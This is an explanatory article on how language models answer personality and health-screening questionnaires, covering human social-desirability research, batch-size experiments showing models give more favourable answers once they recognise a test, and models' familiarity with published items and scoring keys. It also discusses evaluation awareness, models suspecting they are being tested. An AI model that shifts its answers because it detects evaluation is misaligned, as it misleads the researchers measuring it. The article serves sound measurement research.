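# Social desirability and familiarity with the test in language models' questionnaire answers

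## Personality questionnaires and desirable answers in human testing

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "Make friends easily" or "Worry about things", and people rate how well each one describes them. Psychologists convert the ratings into scores, which they treat as measurements of lasting traits. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of writing. Published work often reports the scores as facts about the models, for example that one model is more agreeable than another or less neurotic than the average person.

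Two things can distort language models' scores on personality questionnaires. Models tend to give more favourable answers when the statements are recognisably from a personality test. Many of the questionnaires also appear in models' training data, because the statements and scoring rules have circulated online for decades. Psychologists have studied favourable answers from people since the mid-twentieth century, and most of the concepts that researchers now apply to models come from that work. Psychologists worried less about prior knowledge of the test, since few people who fill in a personality questionnaire have studied it.

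### The Big Five and the scoring key

Much of the research on models uses the Big Five, which describes personality by five broad traits. Extraversion covers sociability and social confidence, agreeableness covers a person's attitude towards other people, conscientiousness covers diligence and order, and openness to experience covers curiosity and imagination. Neuroticism is a proneness to stress, worry and low mood, and some questionnaires score it in the opposite direction and call it emotional stability. Each trait is a dimension on which everyone has a position, and psychologists originally intended neither end to be the better one. But people favour low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits, as Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*.

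An attribute of this kind is called a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so a questionnaire measures it through many items. Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, acknowledge that a single well-worded question can be surprisingly valid for some constructs, but they advise using several because together they usually give a more reliable score. A typical item is a statement rated on a five-point Likert scale, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The labels vary a little. *Personality Development during Teacher Preparation* used agreement labels for a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, while *The Polish version of the Cultural Intelligence Scale* used labels from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" for a related 20-item questionnaire.

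The scoring key is the rule that says which trait each item counts towards and in which direction. Two items from the set that Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* show how it works. "Make friends easily" counts towards extraversion, so on a five-point scale an answer of 4 scores 4. "Keep others at a distance" counts against extraversion, so the scorer reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6, and an answer of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4. The average is 4, a full point above the midpoint of the scale. A scorer who forgot the reversal would average 4 and 2, get 3, and take a sociable person for a middling one. (On a seven-point scale the reversed answer is 8 minus the original.)

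### The questionnaires that recur in research on models

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 such statements, which anyone can download along with the scoring keys. Researchers assemble questionnaires from it, so two studies that "used the IPIP" may share few items. Several of its item sets imitate the NEO-PI-R, a commercial inventory that Paulhus and Vazire call the most widely used of those that divide the Big Five into narrower traits. Salecha and colleagues gave models 100 IPIP items written to match the five domains of the NEO-PI-R. Okada and colleagues also began with 100 IPIP items, dropped two about voting, and selected 60 of the rest.

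The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) is a fixed list of 44 short phrases that Oliver John, Eileen Donahue and Robert Kentle wrote in 1991. Each phrase completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who…", and respondents rate it on a five-point agreement scale. Each of the five traits has eight to ten items. Sixteen items are reverse-scored, including four of the nine for agreeableness but only two of the ten for openness.

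Measuring values, the goals a person thinks important, requires a different questionnaire. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten basic values, including power, security, benevolence and self-direction, developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40). It contains 40 brief portraits of imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich and wants expensive things. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. The PVQ-40 has no reversed items. Instead, researchers usually correct for a general habit of rating everything high or low by subtracting each respondent's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores show how important each value is to the respondent relative to the others.

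### Agreeing with everything, and agreeing with what sounds good

A response bias is a systematic influence on questionnaire answers other than the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. Careless errors go in both directions and largely average out over many items, but a bias pushes many answers the same way and so affects the score. Paulhus and Vazire distinguish biases by how long they last. A response set is tied to a situation, such as when a job applicant exaggerates on one application and nowhere else, while a person's response style persists across questionnaires and over time.

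Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Its clearest sign is agreement with both "happy" and "not happy". It distorts scores when all the items of a scale point the same way. Paulhus and Vazire observe that on most anxiety questionnaires, the majority of items list symptoms, so someone who agrees with all of them may be very anxious or may just agree with everything. The standard remedy is a balanced key, in which half the items count towards the trait and half against it. Someone who agrees indiscriminately then gains points on one half and loses them on the other. However, items that point the same way tend to correlate more strongly with each other than items that point in opposite directions. A balanced scale therefore looks less internally consistent, and a statistical analysis may find two traits where there is one.

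Socially desirable responding is a different habit, in which respondents answer in the direction that people judge favourably instead of the accurate one. The answer depends on the content of the statement, so a balanced key does not protect against it. Three imaginary respondents' answers to the two extraversion items, on a five-point scale, illustrate this.

| Respondent | "Make friends easily" | "Keep others at a distance" (reversed) | Extraversion score |
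|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sociable and candid | 4, scores 4 | 2, scores 4 | 4 |
| Agrees with everything | 5, scores 5 | 5, scores 1 | 3 |
| Picks whatever sounds best | 5, scores 5 | 1, scores 5 | 5 |

On a questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reversed items, a respondent who agrees with everything scores at the midpoint. A respondent who always picks the better-sounding answer still gets the highest possible score, because the favourable answer to a reversed item is usually "disagree", which raises the score.

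A statement's social desirability is how favourably people in general judge it, regardless of who is answering the questionnaire. Researchers measure it by asking judges to rate statements. In ratings collected by Okada and colleagues, on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), "Make friends easily" scored 8.07 and "Keep others at a distance" scored 2.70. The judges were two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for a sample of 100 adjectives each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with published human ratings. Items for the same trait can differ greatly in desirability. "Keep others at a distance" and "Don't talk a lot" both count against extraversion, but the second scored 4.98, almost exactly neutral, so respondents who wanted to look good would have little reason to distort their answer to it.

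Extreme responding, a preference for the end points of the scale, can look like desirable responding because both turn a 4 into a 5 and a 2 into a 1. Neutral items help to tell the two apart because someone who prefers extremes will use the end points on those items too.

### How psychologists came to define social desirability

Allen Edwards brought the idea into personality testing with a study in 1953. One group of students judged how desirable 140 trait statements were, and another group said whether the statements described them. The higher a statement's average desirability rating, the more people tended to endorse it, with a correlation of 0.87 across the statements.

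The correlation does not show whether people claim good traits because the traits sound good or because most people really have them. Kindness, for example, could be both admired and common. Psychologists still disagree about whether desirable answers are error or truth. Edwards later built a scale to measure how much individuals differ in giving desirable answers, using 39 items from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire about psychiatric symptoms. He kept only items for which all ten judges agreed on the desirable answer.

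In *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, Crowne and Marlowe (1960) found a flaw in an earlier desirability scale. A college student who denies having disturbed sleep earns a point for desirability, but most students do sleep well, so a high score may only reflect good health. Crowne and Marlowe therefore looked for statements about conduct that the culture approves of but hardly anyone lives up to, and for which neither answer suggests illness. Respondents earn a point for answering "true" to "I have never intensely disliked anyone" or "false" to "I like to gossip at times". A respondent who collects many such points is probably not describing themselves accurately. The MMPI already had a lie scale based on the same principle, and researchers have since given lie scales to language models.

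They began with 50 candidate statements and kept the 47 for which ten judges agreed well enough on the desirable answer. From a trial with 76 students, they then chose the 33 that best separated high scorers from low ones. Eighteen of these earn a point for "true" and fifteen for "false", so answering "true" to every statement cannot produce a high score. Scores were stable over time, with a correlation of 0.89 when 31 people took the test twice, a month apart.

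The new scale correlated much less strongly with symptom scales than the Edwards scale did. In a sample of 37 people, the Edwards scale correlated at −0.72 with the MMPI's depression scale and −0.77 with its schizophrenia scale, compared with −0.27 and −0.40 for the new scale. The sample is small, but the gap appears on most of the clinical scales. Among 120 students, the two desirability scales correlated with each other at only 0.35, which is low for two scales that are both called measures of social desirability.

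The paper also used "social desirability" in a new sense. Edwards had used the term mainly for where a statement falls on a scale of desirability. Crowne and Marlowe used it for a respondent's need to win approval by answering in a culturally acceptable way. Crowne later described their scale in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983) as a measure of dependence on approval and of defensiveness. Edwards's sense is more useful for language models because it doesn't depend on the respondent having any needs.

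Delroy Paulhus then examined whether desirable responding was a single tendency. His 1984 paper *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* applied factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of measures that rise and fall together, to the desirability scales then in common use. It found two factors: self-deception, in which people believe their own inflated descriptions, and impression management, in which they consciously perform for an audience. A further study had people answer under anonymous and public conditions. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most when the answers were public, as expected if that factor reflects a performance for an audience. Paulhus recommended that testers control for impression management but not for self-deception.

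The 2002 version added a second distinction, based on the content of the claim. According to the Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, combining this with the level of awareness gives four styles of self-presentation. The content can be agentic (about competence and standing) or communal (about being a good and considerate member of a group). Someone can exaggerate their brilliance and be candid about their temper, or the reverse.

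The part of this scheme that concerns awareness is hard to apply to a language model. Distinguishing an honest but inflated belief from a deliberate performance assumes that the respondent has a view of itself, which its answers may or may not match. The comparison between anonymous and public answers is easier to apply, since an experimenter only has to change the apparent audience and see whether the scores change.

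The pattern that Edwards found also appears in modern questionnaires. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, illustrate it with two invented people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, who are equally extraverted. Jill responds only to what an item describes, while Jack also responds to how popular it sounds, so his ratings exceed hers on popular items and match hers on neutral ones. To test for this effect, the researchers calculated each item's average rating, after reverse-scoring the reversed items, and its correlation with scales for self-deception and impression management. In an IPIP version of the NEO inventory, which 1,698 Swedish speakers had filled in online, the two figures correlated at 0.37 for self-deception and 0.31 for impression management. In a set of 100 trait adjectives, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.51. So the items that people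 rate highest tend to be the ones that enhancers rate even higher, though these correlations are much weaker than the 0.87 in Edwards's study, which measured something slightly different.

### How far people move their scores

An instructed-faking experiment is the most direct way to measure how much people can distort their questionnaire answers to look good. Participants answer the questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. In a common variant, one group answers honestly and another fakes.

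Researchers report the difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the average faked score minus the average honest score, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary among people. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of half a standard deviation moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and a shift of one standard deviation moves them to the 84th.

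Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones pooled experiments comparing faked and honest answers in a 1999 meta-analysis. When separate groups faked and answered honestly, the fakers scored between 0.48 and 0.65 standard deviations higher, depending on the trait. When the same people did both, the increase ranged from 0.47 standard deviations for agreeableness to 0.93 for emotional stability, and was 0.89 for conscientiousness. People can therefore fake all five traits by enough to change most interpretations of an individual's score.

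These figures show how much people can change their answers when a researcher asks them to. They usually change them less when they do so unasked, with something at stake. Scott Birkeland and colleagues (2006) compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.16 higher on agreeableness, 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. Applicants for sales jobs inflated different traits from other applicants, which suggests that people work out what an employer wants more than they follow a uniform urge to look good. The comparison is less controlled than an experiment, though, since applicants may also differ from non-applicants in other ways.

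The format of the test also matters. In a more recent meta-analysis, Andrew Speer and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary rating scales with forced-choice tests, in which respondents must choose between statements. Okada and colleagues cite it as one of several reviews in which forced choice reduces faking, and they use its figures as their human benchmark. They warn that the pooled studies used different questionnaires and scoring methods, and that not all of them matched the paired statements for desirability. Differences between the meta-analysis's averages and results from language models may therefore come partly from differences between the tests.

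Human standard deviations also serve as the unit for shifts in models' scores, because a raw difference on a five-point scale is hard to interpret by itself. The conversions in Salecha and colleagues imply that one standard deviation among people is about 0.55 points for openness and 0.82 for extraversion. A one-point rise in a model's average is therefore about 1.8 standard deviations for openness and 1.2 for extraversion. Using this unit does not imply that models vary among themselves as people do.

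Okada and colleagues report a similar-looking statistic, *d*z, which divides the average shift by the spread of the shifts. If everyone shifts by nearly the same amount, that spread is tiny, so *d*z is very large even when the average shift is modest. When honest and faked scores have the same spread and correlate at *r*, *d*z equals *d* divided by the square root of 2(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.5, the two statistics are equal. At 0.9, a shift of half a human standard deviation gives a *d*z of about 1.1. Comparisons between studies, or between models and people, are misleading if readers treat the two statistics as the same unit.

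### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

A model receives a questionnaire as a text prompt that contains the instructions and the items. Salecha and colleagues used instructions similar to those that people get, but also required the model to reply with exactly one number per item. A short program can then apply the scoring key.

A model can take into account only what is in its context window, the stretch of text it processes at one time. Within a single window, it processes item 20 together with the nineteen items before it and the answers to them. In a fresh window, it has no access to earlier questions. Experimenters can therefore control whether earlier items can affect an answer, which they cannot do with people, who can't forget questions when asked to. They can put all 100 items in one prompt, or ask each item in its own window, and compare the scores.

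The answers also vary between runs. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less likely options more likely to be picked, while at zero the output is nearly fixed. Researchers therefore repeat the questionnaire and average the results, with 30 repetitions per condition in the main experiments of Salecha and colleagues. The repetitions show how stable one model's answers are, but they can't be treated as 30 respondents or used to estimate how much people's answers differ. When researchers have access to a model's probabilities, they can instead compute the expected answer directly by multiplying each number from 1 to 5 by its probability and adding the products.

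In some studies the model answers as itself, while in others it is given a persona, a description of an imaginary person, and answers as that person would. Okada and colleagues wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, so they could check whether the model's scores matched the profile in the prompt. Researchers can't make this check when a model answers as itself, because no one knows its true score in advance.

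The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a personality item, it may produce a rating, another item, or a paragraph from a psychology textbook, any of which could plausibly follow. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to act as an assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies, then reinforce the replies that people or other models rate higher. Chatbots are post-trained models. Okada and colleagues studied nine post-trained models and find it unsurprising that systems trained to be helpful and inoffensive give idealised answers.

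Comparing a model's base and post-trained versions can help show where a favourable lean comes from. If the base model already has it, the training text is a likely source. If it appears only afterwards, post-training probably put it there. However, base models follow questionnaire instructions poorly. One that picks numbers at random will score close to 3 on every balanced five-point scale, and that score doesn't measure the model's lean, even though it looks like a lack of bias.

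## How models' answers shift when the items reveal a personality test

Salecha and colleagues were the first to show that a language model's personality scores depend on how many questionnaire items it gets at once. Their paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in December 2024, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they used. They divided their 100 IPIP items into batches of 1 to 20 and gave each batch in a new chat session with a fresh context window.

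The rating scale and scoring key stayed the same, and the instructions changed only in the number of ratings requested. A questionnaire that measures a stable property of a model should give roughly the same scores however an experimenter divides it up.

When the batch size rose from 1 item to 20, GPT-4's scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points on the five-point scale, or 1.22 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, or 1.10 human standard deviations. All five scores moved in the direction that people favour, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

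A shift of that size would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. It is larger than any of the average shifts that Viswesvaran and Ones found in people who faked on request. GPT-4's prompts did not include an instruction to make a good impression, which Okada and colleagues later gave to other models.

Salecha and colleagues found that models' scores move towards the favourable end when the test becomes recognisable. They call this a social desirability bias, but "desirability shift" is a more neutral name because it implies no particular cause.

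### Eight models at one and ten items

The researchers also compared eight models from four developers, this time at 1 and 10 items per batch. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which models saw five random items and had to identify their source. Salecha and colleagues give one recognition figure for the two versions of Claude 3.

| Model (developer) | Average shift in points | Shift in human standard deviations | Recognised a personality survey from five items |
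|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 55% |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 0.26 | 0.37 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 45% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.71 | 1.06 | over 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.22 | 0.29 | over 90% (Claude 3) |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 0.41 | 0.62 | over 90% (Claude 3) |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 0.12 | 0.18 | – |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 0.67 | 0.98 | over 90% |

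All eight models shifted, and among models from the same developer, the newer or larger ones shifted more. Two pairs help separate the effect of newness from that of size. Both Llama models have 70 billion parameters, yet the newer one shifted more than five times as far. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus belong to the same generation, and Opus, the larger model, shifted about twice as far. Each comparison rests on a single pair, and the models may differ in other ways, such as their training data.

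The paper's abstract makes GPT-4 and Llama 3 look further apart than they are. It puts GPT-4's shift at 1.20 and Llama 3's at 0.98, but the first figure comes from batches of 20 and the second from batches of 10. At 10 items, GPT-4's shift was 1.06. (The paper also dates all its experiments to between August and December 2023, which can't be right for Claude 3 and Llama 3, since both came out in 2024.)

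Scores cannot go above 5, so a model that already gives favourable answers to single items has little room to move. From an openness score of 4.6, for example, it can gain at most 0.4 points. A small shift therefore does not mean that a model describes itself modestly. The averages in the table ignore the direction of each change, so random variation between runs adds a little to all of them. This matters most for Llama 2, whose average change was only 0.12 points.

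### Recognising the test

Salecha and colleagues argue that the shift occurs because the model infers from the items that it is being evaluated and adjusts its answers. A single item could come from almost anywhere, but several together reveal a personality test.

The recognition figures partly support this. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could nearly always tell what five random items were for, so 10 or 20 items were more than enough. But models that recognised the survey more often did not always shift more. GPT-3.5 recognised it less often than PaLM 2 but shifted more. Claude 3 and GPT-4 both had recognition rates above 90%, but Claude 3 Haiku shifted by only 0.29 human standard deviations and Opus by 0.62. The paper describes recognition and shift as apparently correlated, but it has recognition rates for only a handful of models. Newer models are also better at most things, including using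 long prompts, and any of these abilities might produce the same correlation.

GPT-4's scores also kept shifting after recognition was nearly complete. It could usually identify the survey from five items, but its shift grew from 1.06 at 10 items to 1.20 at 20. This small increase might be due to the last few percentage points of recognition, or equally to something else in the longer prompts.

The recognition experiment is also limited because it asked models directly where the items came from. A model that can answer that question may not use the same knowledge when it rates the items. A plain-language article from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, *large language models just want to be liked*, does not make this distinction. It reports that models always work out that they are filling in a psychological survey after a handful of questions. The experiment did not show this,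 and two of the models failed to identify the survey about half the time even when asked.

A further experiment tested the explanation more directly by naming the test. When GPT-4 was told that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its scores moved towards the favourable end even if the prompt contained only one item. The effect was about as large as when it received five items at once without being told this. This is the best evidence in the paper that recognition matters, because naming the test adds hardly any other text to the prompt.

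### What the controls rule out

Salecha and colleagues ran several other versions of the questionnaire to test simpler explanations. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, which might increase with the number of items in a batch. The standard questionnaire already mixes normal and reversed items, but the researchers also wrote a version with only reversed items, using negations, and a version with no reversed items.

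With only reversed items, agreeing more would lower a model's extraversion score. GPT-4 still shifted towards the favourable end, by 0.37 points (0.54 human standard deviations), so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items, cannot explain the whole effect. With no reversed items, it shifted by 0.76 points (1.15 human standard deviations), about as much as on the standard questionnaire.

The results don't support acquiescence as the explanation for the half of the shift that disappeared. If agreement added to the shift on normal items and subtracted from it on reversed ones, a questionnaire that mixes the two should produce a shift between 0.54 and 1.15. The standard questionnaire produced 1.22 in this comparison. Salecha and colleagues point instead to the tendency of reversed items to group separately from normal ones, as they do in people's answers. Models may also have overlooked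 some of the "not"s and answered those items in the wrong direction, which would shrink the shift whatever its cause.

Models' answers might also shift because they have memorised responses to particular items. The researchers reworded the items by hand and found a similar shift, so the effect does not depend on the exact published wording. However, a reworded question about worrying or making friends still looks like part of a personality questionnaire, so paraphrasing does not hide the purpose of the test.

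The researchers also tested three item orders: the original IPIP sequence, a random order within each trait, and a random order across the whole questionnaire. The order made little difference, so the shift in answers can't be explained by a few items happening to sit next to others that drew favourable answers.

Temperature made little difference to the shift either, at settings of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. At 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so the shift there means that the most probable answers changed. Picking unlikely answers less often in longer prompts can also move a model's average, but it could not cause that shift.

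The models' answers were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to different items rise and fall together, was above 0.8 for each trait and above 0.93 for the whole questionnaire. Researchers usually consider 0.7 adequate. The models were therefore not picking numbers at random, but their answers were not necessarily accurate, because a habit of choosing favourable answers also raises alpha.

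### What else changes with batch size

None of these controls separates recognition of the test from the other effects of putting more items in the prompt. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which uses models to answer questionnaires on behalf of particular people, lists reduced attention to individual items among the risks of putting a whole questionnaire in one prompt. A model that attends less to each item might rate them all from a general impression of the character it should describe, and for a helpful assistant that impression is likely to be favourable.

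Earlier ratings in a batch can also influence later ones. Suppose a model rates "Make friends easily" at 5. People who give that answer usually rate "Keep others at a distance" low, so a model that has learned from human writing may do the same to stay consistent. Small tendencies in the early ratings could grow over a batch of 20 items. Changing the order of the items doesn't remove this effect, because every order has earlier and later answers, but presenting each item in a separate session does.

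When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its neuroticism score was 2.87, close to both the scale's midpoint of 3 and the human average of 3.04 that *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives for a different Big Five questionnaire. The score could describe an average temperament, or GPT-4 could have had little to go on and chosen the middle of the scale. If it chose the middle for that reason, its single-item answers were not a candid self-description that the larger batches then distorted.

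Scores that begin near the midpoint can move either way, so a noncommittal starting point does not explain why GPT-4's scores moved towards the favourable end on all five traits. GPT-4 may have presented itself favourably because it was in a test. Alternatively, post-training may have given it a favourable character, which came through more clearly when it had enough items to understand what the prompt was asking for. The batch-size experiment measures the difference between two sets of answers but cannot show which set describes the model better.

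Some of these objections don't apply when the prompt names the test but contains only one item. The model then has no earlier ratings to match and no other items to divert its attention. The label adds only a few words, so prompt length is very unlikely to explain the change in scores. Because scores still changed, none of these features of a long prompt is necessary for a shift, though they could still contribute when the prompt contains 20 items.

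The objection about noncommittal answers still holds. The words "Big Five personality survey" reveal to the model that it is taking a test, but they also clarify that an ambiguous phrase such as "Worry about things" is meant as a statement about its own character. Either piece of information could move an answer away from the midpoint. A prompt that asked for the same self-description without mentioning a test would be a useful comparison. If the scores moved just as far, recognition of the test would not be the reason.

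Recognising a questionnaire is different from expecting someone to judge the answers. Salecha and colleagues varied how easily a model could recognise the test, but they did not vary who would apparently see the results, as Paulhus did with people. Their experiments support the claim that recognition affects scores, at least for GPT-4, but do not establish that models shift their answers because they think they are being evaluated.

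### The same comparison with health questionnaires

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) extends the comparison between single items and whole questionnaires beyond personality testing, to four questionnaires that doctors and researchers use to screen for health problems. The GAD-7 covers anxiety, the PHQ-9 depression, and the AUDIT harmful drinking. The FANTASTIC questionnaire covers lifestyle and is the only one on which a higher score is better.

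Four OpenAI models answered the questionnaires in April 2025: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1 and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The prompts asked them to imagine being "a random member of the public". The models received each item in a separate call in one condition and saw the whole questionnaire in the other. O'Malley collected 100 complete sets of answers for each model, questionnaire and condition, and replaced any refusals, which sometimes occurred on items about topics such as self-harm.

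Each cell below gives the average score with single items, followed by the average with the whole questionnaire. The human averages come from large surveys of the general population.

| Questionnaire and range | Human average | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7, anxiety (0–21) | about 3 | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 |
| PHQ-9, depression (0–27) | about 3 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 |
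| AUDIT, alcohol (0–40) | 3.8 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 |
| FANTASTIC, lifestyle (up to 100, higher is healthier) | 73.9 | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations, the answers became significantly more favourable when the model received the whole questionnaire. Both exceptions were on the AUDIT. GPT-4o's answers became slightly more favourable, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking.

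The size of the shift varied widely between models and scales. GPT-4o mini shifted by 2.4 human standard deviations on anxiety and 3.4 on depression, while o1 shifted by only 0.9 and 0.7. On alcohol, o1 shifted most, by 1.3, and o1-mini shifted by 0.8, while GPT-4o hardly shifted and GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.8 in the unfavourable direction. On lifestyle, all four shifted by 0.9 to 1.4. O'Malley concludes that researchers cannot remove the effect by subtracting the same amount from every model's scores.

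The article also reports values of Cohen's *d* as high as 8.6, far larger than human results. Here *d* is the shift divided by the variation between repeated runs of the same model. That variation is very small, which makes *d* large.

When the four models in this experiment saw one item at a time, they all scored in the range for moderate or severe anxiety and depression, which would be unlikely for a randomly chosen member of the public. O'Malley considers whether they were simply choosing answers near the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average single-item answer was between 1.9 and 2.3 on the anxiety questionnaire and between 1.5 and 1.9 on the depression questionnaire. These averages are at or somewhat above the midpoint of 1.5, so the explanation is plausible for those two questionnaires.

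It fits the alcohol questionnaire, the AUDIT, less well. The two GPT-4o models began near the bottom of its scale, which runs from 0 to 40. O'Malley describes the o1 models as well above the midpoint, but this seems to be a mistake, since the midpoint is 20 and they scored 11.7 and 13.1. The argument still holds, because neither pair of models was close to the midpoint.

The human averages suggest another explanation, which the article does not discuss. A model asked to imitate an ordinary person may do it better when it can see that the items form a screening questionnaire, on which most people report few problems. Its answers would then become more favourable because they became more realistic. On the anxiety, depression and lifestyle questionnaires, all four models moved closer to the human average when they saw every item, as did o1 and o1-mini on the alcohol questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's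 odd result on the alcohol questionnaire also makes more sense under this explanation, because its score started below the human average and ended above it.

This explanation is only a suggestion. O'Malley warns against close comparison with the human averages, since they come from particular populations and nobody knows what sort of person a model simulates when the prompt doesn't specify one. The explanation also doesn't apply to GPT-4's personality scores, because GPT-4 was not simulating an ordinary person in that experiment, and its neuroticism score began near the human average and moved away from it.

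O'Malley considers recognition of the evaluation the simplest explanation that fits earlier work, relying mainly on the experiment in which Salecha and colleagues named the test. But O'Malley states in the article that the study's design cannot separate recognition from the other effects of a longer prompt. For example, a whole questionnaire might make a model write in a more clinical register, whether or not it infers that it is being assessed. The article is more cautious than the abstract O'Malley submitted in January 2026, where O'Malley wrote that models under-report stigmatised symptoms and behaviour "when they detect evaluation".

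O'Malley proposes two inexpensive experiments to distinguish between the explanations, both of which keep the prompt length constant. One would place each item among neutral filler text, so that the single-item prompt is as long as the full questionnaire. The other would either reveal or conceal the purpose of the questions.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the batch-size experiment on current models. The most recent models in O'Malley's comparison date from 2024, and the article calls for replication on newer models and other developers' models. Bigger and newer models shifted more in the original study, but it is unclear whether that trend has continued. It may have reversed if current models already answer single items so favourably that they have little room to shift.

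Much of the later literature relies on the original result. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, cites Salecha and colleagues for the effect on personality scores. It also describes a related finding that models avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in indirect, contextual prompts. This too suggests that answers depend on how obvious a question's purpose is, though direct and indirect questions also differ in other ways.

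Newer models score favourably on personality questionnaires. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave GPT-5 the BFI 20 times. The model averaged 4.69 for both openness and conscientiousness, compared with human averages of 3.98 and 3.55. It averaged 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for humans, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. These differences range from about 0.8 to 1.6 human standard deviations, all in the favourable direction. The exception was extraversion, on which GPT-5 scored 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. GPT-4o scored similarly on extraversion, at 3.15, while GPT-3.5 scored 3.78.

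These results are levels rather than shifts, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would answer less favourably if items were given one at a time. They are evidence against the idea that models push every trait as far as possible towards its favourable end. People also view extraversion favourably, and GPT-4's extraversion rose with batch size along with its other favourable traits.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models. Post-trained models had more desirable scores than their base versions, but that result compares models, not ways of presenting the items. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* does compare whole questionnaires with single items, but to test whether long prompts make a model worse at answering as a particular user. A shift in its results would therefore not mean the same thing as a shift when a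 model answers as itself.

Giving items one at a time also no longer reliably indicates that a study concealed the test. The neutral prompt in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) contains a single item, but it begins by telling the model that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire. GPT-4's single-item scores shifted in a similar condition, where Salecha and colleagues named the test. Comparing scores across studies therefore requires the exact prompt as well as the batch size.

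Developers have measured how often their models recognise other kinds of evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1's written speculation about being in a test was in line with that of previous models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports signs of such suspicion in that model's internal activity in about 29% of transcripts. Those tests simulate situations such as office work and attempts at misuse, and are designed to look real. A list of 20 statements about worrying and making friends is not disguised in this way, so models probably recognise personality questionnaires much more often.

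## What models know of published questionnaires and their scoring keys

Instrument familiarity is what a respondent already knows about a particular published test. For example, a model may remember "is reserved" as an item from the Big Five Inventory. It may also know that the item measures extraversion and is reverse-scored, so strong disagreement earns five points. It may know typical results, such as the average extraversion score in a large sample. The model may or may not use any of this knowledge when it rates itself on the item.

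A model can know parts of a published questionnaire and its scoring key without knowing the rest, and this knowledge changes a score only if the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor who knows the PHQ-9 and its scoring by heart can still fill it in honestly. Researchers rarely try to avoid familiar material. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, they commonly keep the original items of a structured test and only reformat them as prompts.

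### Items and keys in training text

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) has had a public website since 1998. One of its pages, *New IPIP 50 item scale*, prints 50 Big Five items with a code beside each. "Am the life of the party" is coded (1+) because it counts towards extraversion, and "Don't talk a lot" is coded (1-) because it counts against it. The page's instructions are for researchers to leave the codes out of the questionnaire they give to people, but a program that collects web pages to train a language model would copy the codes along with the items. Thomas Tedone scraped the site to build the spreadsheet behind the IPIP's *A Table Showing Which IPIP Items are Currently Assigned to Which Scales*.

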